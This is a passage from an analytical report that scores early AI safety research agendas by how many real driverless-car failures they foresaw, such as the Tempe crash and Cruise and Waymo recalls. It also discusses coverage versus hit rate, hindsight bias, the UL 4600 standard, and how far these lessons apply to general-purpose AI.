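| Scenes unlike the training data | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Categories nobody can fully define, such as "closed lane" | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| New surprises after each fix | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Poor visibility that the software may not detect | – | 2 (provisional) | – | – | – |
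| Danger detected, wrong response | – | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Pedestrian's path mispredicted (Tempe) | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| Oncoming car's path mispredicted (Cruise's left turn) | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Bus or towed pickup mispredicted | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Update breaks something that worked | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Driver stops watching | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Car stops in a dangerous place | 2 | – | – | – | – |
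| Car injures someone while clearing a crash scene | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Remote staff give a wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Remote staff are overloaded | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Many cars in a fleet stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Road tests too short to prove safety | 2 | – | – | – | 3 (RAND) |
| Old evidence loses value after an update | – | – | – | – | 1 (RAND) |
| People disable cars with simple tools | – | 1 | – | – | – |
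| Weak safety management | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (older books) |

Only 4 of the machine learning researchers' 13 grades are a 2 or better, compared with 6 of the safety engineers' 10. The machine learning papers were general enough to touch on many failures, but often didn't explain them.

### Two ways to score a list of warnings

Engineers score a pedestrian detector with two numbers: the share of real pedestrians that it detects, and the share of its detections that really are pedestrians. A detector that labels everything a pedestrian gets a perfect score on the first and a terrible score on the second. The same two measures work for a list of hazards:

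coverage = problems that came about and had been named ÷ all problems that came about

hit rate = named hazards that came about ÷ all named hazards

In classification these are called recall and precision, but "recall" already has another meaning for cars.

The agendas' coverage depends heavily on how much detail we demand. They named the category for 17 of the 19 problems in the table (89%), but also explained the mechanism for only 10 (53%). They gave a concrete scenario for 3 (16%). These counts include RAND's report but not the older books.

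Of the twelve warnings drawn from the agendas, six clearly came true: incomplete specifications, perception errors that mislead prediction, the limits of testing, trouble after updates, inattentive drivers, and the need for a driverless car to stay safe after a fault. Four are doubtful. Two of these concern gaps in training data, which outsiders can't inspect. One concerns misleading confidence scores, and one concerns badly chosen objectives, which explain only part of the school bus case. The remaining two, altered images and damage done while learning by trial and error, have no known case on the road. The hit rate is therefore between 50% and 83%, depending on how many of the doubtful warnings count.

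That is high for warnings about a technology that barely existed, but most of the twelve are broad. The next table uses invented numbers to show how length and vagueness affect the two measures. It assumes that 20 different failures eventually happened.

| List | Failures covered | Coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 concrete scenarios | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 200 concrete scenarios | 16 | 80% | 8% |
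| One entry, "perception errors" | 15 | 75% | 100% |
| The same entry, spelled out as 1,000 concrete scenarios | 15 | 75% | 1.5% |

Making a list of predicted hazards longer raises its coverage but lowers its hit rate. Making the entries vaguer seems to improve both, but when an engineer turns a vague entry into tests, nearly all of the tests concern things that never happen.

A list of predicted failures can be useful even if few of them happen. If a check costs $10,000 and could prevent a $5 million failure, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that failure is above 0.2%. The list of 200 scenarios would make a very good checklist, but a poor guide for someone who has time to work on only five problems.

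### The case that the agendas did well

The agendas explained the mechanism behind about half of these problems, in several cases years in advance. Six years before Cruise's bus crash, Burton and colleagues described how an update can break something that worked. Koopman and Wagner explained in 2016 why a driverless car can't simply switch off when something fails. The researchers had little evidence to work from because there were almost no driverless cars on public roads and companies kept their test data private.

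Some of the warnings also became checks that a company could carry out. Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 in April 2020, with Koopman as its lead technical contributor. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a talk that Wagner gave at an Underwriters Laboratories event in April 2018. Koopman and Wagner, who wrote one of the earliest agendas, helped create a standard within four years of publishing it. The Tempe crash, a month before the talk, may have contributed as much as their paper to starting the project.

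UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) contains long lists of prompts for road vehicles, which Koopman called "Did you think of that?" items. They range from lightning striking a moving car to detecting pieces of black tire tread on fresh black asphalt. The standard grades them from mandatory to recommended, and a company can skip those that don't matter for its vehicle. This is a sensible way to use a list with high coverage and a low hit rate, because someone who knows the vehicle decides which entries apply.

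It is also unfair to treat the agendas purely as predictions. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today", which is a reason to research a problem but little indication of how often it will hurt people. They did name three trends that they expected to make accidents more important: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex environments, and greater autonomy. For driving, the first took much longer to matter than the other two.

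### The case that the matches flatter them

"Perception errors" and "unexpected changes in the environment" would each have matched almost any crash that a driverless car could have. A grade of 1 and the 89% figure therefore provide almost no evidence of foresight. A fair test would also compare the agendas with what an outsider could have written. A driving instructor asked in 2016 what might confuse a driverless car would probably have mentioned roadworks, floods and police officers directing traffic.

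The early papers also seldom put numbers on their warnings. A forecast stated as a probability can be graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. An 80% forecast that a software update would lead to a fleet-wide recall by 2026 would score 0.04, and a 20% forecast would score 0.64. A paper that only lists updates as a problem can't be scored. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not rank its five problems by likelihood either, so a car maker couldn't have learned from it to worry more about distributional shift than unsafe exploration. "Driving to Safety" is the main exception, and its warning is the easiest to check.

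Hindsight may have made the matches look closer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, and for most of them that sentence was false. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been.

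In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The estimated likelihood of a Gurkha victory, for instance, rose from 21% to 38%. The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

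This second effect is more worrying here. The 2017 safety case by Burton and colleagues includes updates and image filters in the same list, but anyone who reads it after the school bus recall will notice the sentence about updates and pass over the one about image filters.

Hindsight bias is probably real, though its size in any particular setting is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The successful study repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people knew the outcome but had to answer as if they did not, and found a moderate effect. Trying to ignore the outcome may help somewhat. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people's average estimate for the actual outcome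 fell from 59% to 49% when they were told to judge as if they did not know it.

Hindsight may also have biased the grades in this report, because the cases were chosen and the texts graded after the outcomes were known. If every 2 should have been a 1, the share of problems with an explained mechanism would drop from 53% to 16%.

### How a blind study would work

A better study would hide the outcomes from the graders. Researchers would first fix a rule for selecting failures, such as including every recall of an automated driving system in a set period, so that nobody could pick the ones that suit the agendas. They would describe each failure in a few neutral sentences, without names or dates, and mix in an equal number of plausible failures that never happened, written by engineers who had not read the agendas.

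At least two coders would grade every agenda against every description without knowing which failures were real. Anyone who works on automated driving would recognize the Tempe crash, so the coders should come from another industry.

Suppose the agendas explain the mechanism of 16 of 30 real failures. If they also explain 5 of 30 invented ones, they did reasonably well at identifying which failures would happen. If they explain 14 of the invented ones, their apparent success comes from descriptions broad enough to fit real and invented failures about equally. The study would also show how often two coders agree, which matters because many grades could reasonably move a step on the scale.

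A blinded comparison would give a baseline, which the table of grades lacks. It would still be imperfect, because an invented failure might not have happened yet and some real failures never lead to a recall.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A warning can look wrong because it worked. Suppose a list names 20 hazards, of which 10 would cause failures if nobody acted, and that 5 other failures are not on the list. Companies read the list and prevent 6 of the 10. An observer then sees the following:

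| Measure | If nobody had acted | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 10/20 = 50% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Coverage | 10/15 = 67% | 4/9 = 44% |

Both scores fall because the list was useful. This argument is also a convenient excuse, since anyone who raised a false alarm can say that somebody must have listened. It should count only when there is evidence that a company knew of the warning, changed something because of it, and would otherwise have had the problem.

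Most of the hazards that rarely caused recorded failures don't meet that standard. Some altered signs still fooled a production car in Wang and colleagues' tests, and companies would probably have kept untrained cars out of traffic even if no one had warned them.

There is some evidence that companies used the agendas. Cheng and colleagues' tools helped improve a highway system at Audi. Mobility Engineering reports that Uber, Argo AI, Aurora, Intel and Nissan had people on the 31-member panel that approved UL 4600. Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, had come from NHTSA, and the company had published its own safety case framework in July 2019. But Uber acted after the Tempe crash, which gave it a far stronger reason than any position paper.

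Serving on a standards panel also does not necessarily change how a car is built. A company can meet UL 4600 without announcing it, and the independent assessor may be one of its own employees. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that a developer need not show its safety case to the public. If a prompt in the standard led an engineer to find and fix a dangerous fault before launch, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The agendas may therefore have predicted hazards more accurately than the record suggests, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

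### The 2016 list, read against real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems named by Amodei and colleagues with real-world failures. They paired negative side effects with a lawsuit over Netflix's release of customers' viewing records, and scalable oversight with a system built on IBM's Watson that recommended cancer treatments. For safe exploration, they used the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash near Williston.

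Raji and Dobbe argue that Uber and Tesla were both exploring in public. Uber was collecting data with test cars, and Tesla was collecting it from its customers, so failures were to be expected. Investigators blamed the lack of protection against those failures. Uber already had a way to oversee its operators, but managers rarely used it. The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time but wasn't prepared to. Raji and Dobbe think a technical description such as "absent supervision" doesn't explain why the supervision was absent. They conclude that failures are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction" and instead come from how systems, users and institutions interact.

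This is a valuable correction, and the investigations of Uber and Cruise support much of it. But the match with safe exploration depends on stretching the term. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with a system that tries out actions in order to learn, such as a robot experimenting with a wet mop. Uber's car was not trying out actions to learn from them when it hit a pedestrian. If testing any unfinished product in public counts as exploration, the warning moves from "no known case" to "came about", so widening a definition can easily make a forecast look correct.

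Raji and Dobbe also left out distributional shift, the problem on the list that seems most relevant to driving. Their conclusion is too strong to fit the later recalls. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Waymo's ranked its goals badly. Better management might have caught both faults, but engineers had to correct the software.

### What later reviews call unsolved

The reviews of 2024 and 2025 closely resemble the early agendas. The National Academies found that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, partly because the statistics behind them "discount rare events". Varshney made the same complaint in January 2016. The National Academies' summary lists ten research gaps, including the need for better ways to specify training data, to stop a network from learning accidental correlations, and to express uncertainty about complicated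 predictions such as the future paths of everyone at an intersection.

Researchers have made progress on parts of this. For a simple labeling task, a model can now return a set of labels that is guaranteed to include the right one 99% of the time, if the new images resemble those used for calibration. Methods for proving how a network will behave have advanced more slowly. The National Academies note in their chapter on research that the leading methods are benchmarked on small image collections and remain orders of magnitude short of the scale of the networks used in perception systems.

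In April 2024, several agenda authors, including Koopman, Burton, Gauerhof and Czarnecki, attended a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. Staff from Waymo, NVIDIA, Bosch and the NTSB also took part. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues summarized the discussions in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, without attributing views to individuals. Engineers can use fault models to decide what to test in ordinary hardware and software, but the group concluded that learned models still lack an equivalent theory. It also found no widely accepted measure of when a car is safe enough, and called a safety metric for a learned component a contradiction, since safety is a property of the whole system.

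Seminar participants discussed companies more than the early agendas had. They described conflicts between engineers and corporate representatives on standards committees. They had also seen companies drive a certain distance with a safety driver, then extrapolate from it to justify driving without one. They raised the problem that after a crash, the maker can argue that the next software version has already fixed the cause.

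*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, likewise states that defining safety for a given application and checking that a system meets the definition is an unsolved problem.

The agendas may have identified hard problems correctly, since years of work have not removed them. Alternatively, each generation of researchers may copy the previous list. The National Academies' summary gives some support to the second explanation. None of the ten gaps it lists concerns remote staff or whole fleets stopping at once, although ten Cruise cars had stalled together in San Francisco in 2023. The National Academies' chapter on risks does include the example of stickers on stop signs.

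Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though most of the research problems in these agendas remain open. Engineers evidently worked around them with extra sensors, detailed maps, restricted areas and remote help. An unsolved problem in a research agenda is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a product will do. The workarounds also created new problems, and the agendas anticipated these least well.

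### How far driving is a guide to other AI

The same mechanisms appear in other fields. The National Academies describe medical models that lose accuracy on images from another manufacturer's scanner, much as Burton and colleagues warned would happen with a different camera lens. Drones trained by reinforcement learning beat a champion human pilot on a familiar racetrack but lost to people once the track had changed slightly. In factories, human monitoring breaks down as each person supervises more robots. Warnings about changed inputs, updates and bored supervisors should carry over well, because these problems depend more on training and people than on roads.

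Researchers have also adapted safety case templates first developed for fields such as autonomous vehicles to general-purpose AI models, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes. One adapted template is used to argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

But Lee and colleagues also explain why the older kind of safety case is not enough. Developers build general-purpose models without a full description of what they should do, and discover many of their abilities after training. A model's behavior also varies with the wording of a request, and its supplier may change it without telling the businesses that use it. A car maker in 2016 knew that its product would drive, whereas someone forecasting the hazards of a general-purpose model has to guess what it will be able to do before guessing how that could go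 wrong.

Mistakes in driving are also unusually easy to see. American companies must file crash reports, and the National Academies count more than 3,000 of them. Bad advice from a chatbot may leave no trace, and the person harmed may never connect the harm with the advice. The Watson project discussed by Raji and Dobbe is an intermediate case. A Texas cancer center spent $62 million on it over five years, but the project ended without doctors trusting the tool enough to use it on patients. An internal investigation revealed this, and no agency had required a report.

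If experts could explain only about half of the problems in advance for a narrow task with familiar rules, we might expect them to do worse for systems that can attempt almost anything. But other kinds of software are easier to test. Developers can put millions of questions to a language model in a day without endangering anyone in traffic, so they may find hazards by experiment that driving researchers had to imagine. Such testing would have done little, though, to predict failures like the overload of Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco, which arose only at the scale of a fleet.

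Waymo could also learn from repeated failures, because none of its sixteen collisions with chains and gates hurt anyone. If a hazard could do enormous damage the first time, engineers would have to prevent it using the warning alone, and a warning as general as "perception errors" would help them very little.
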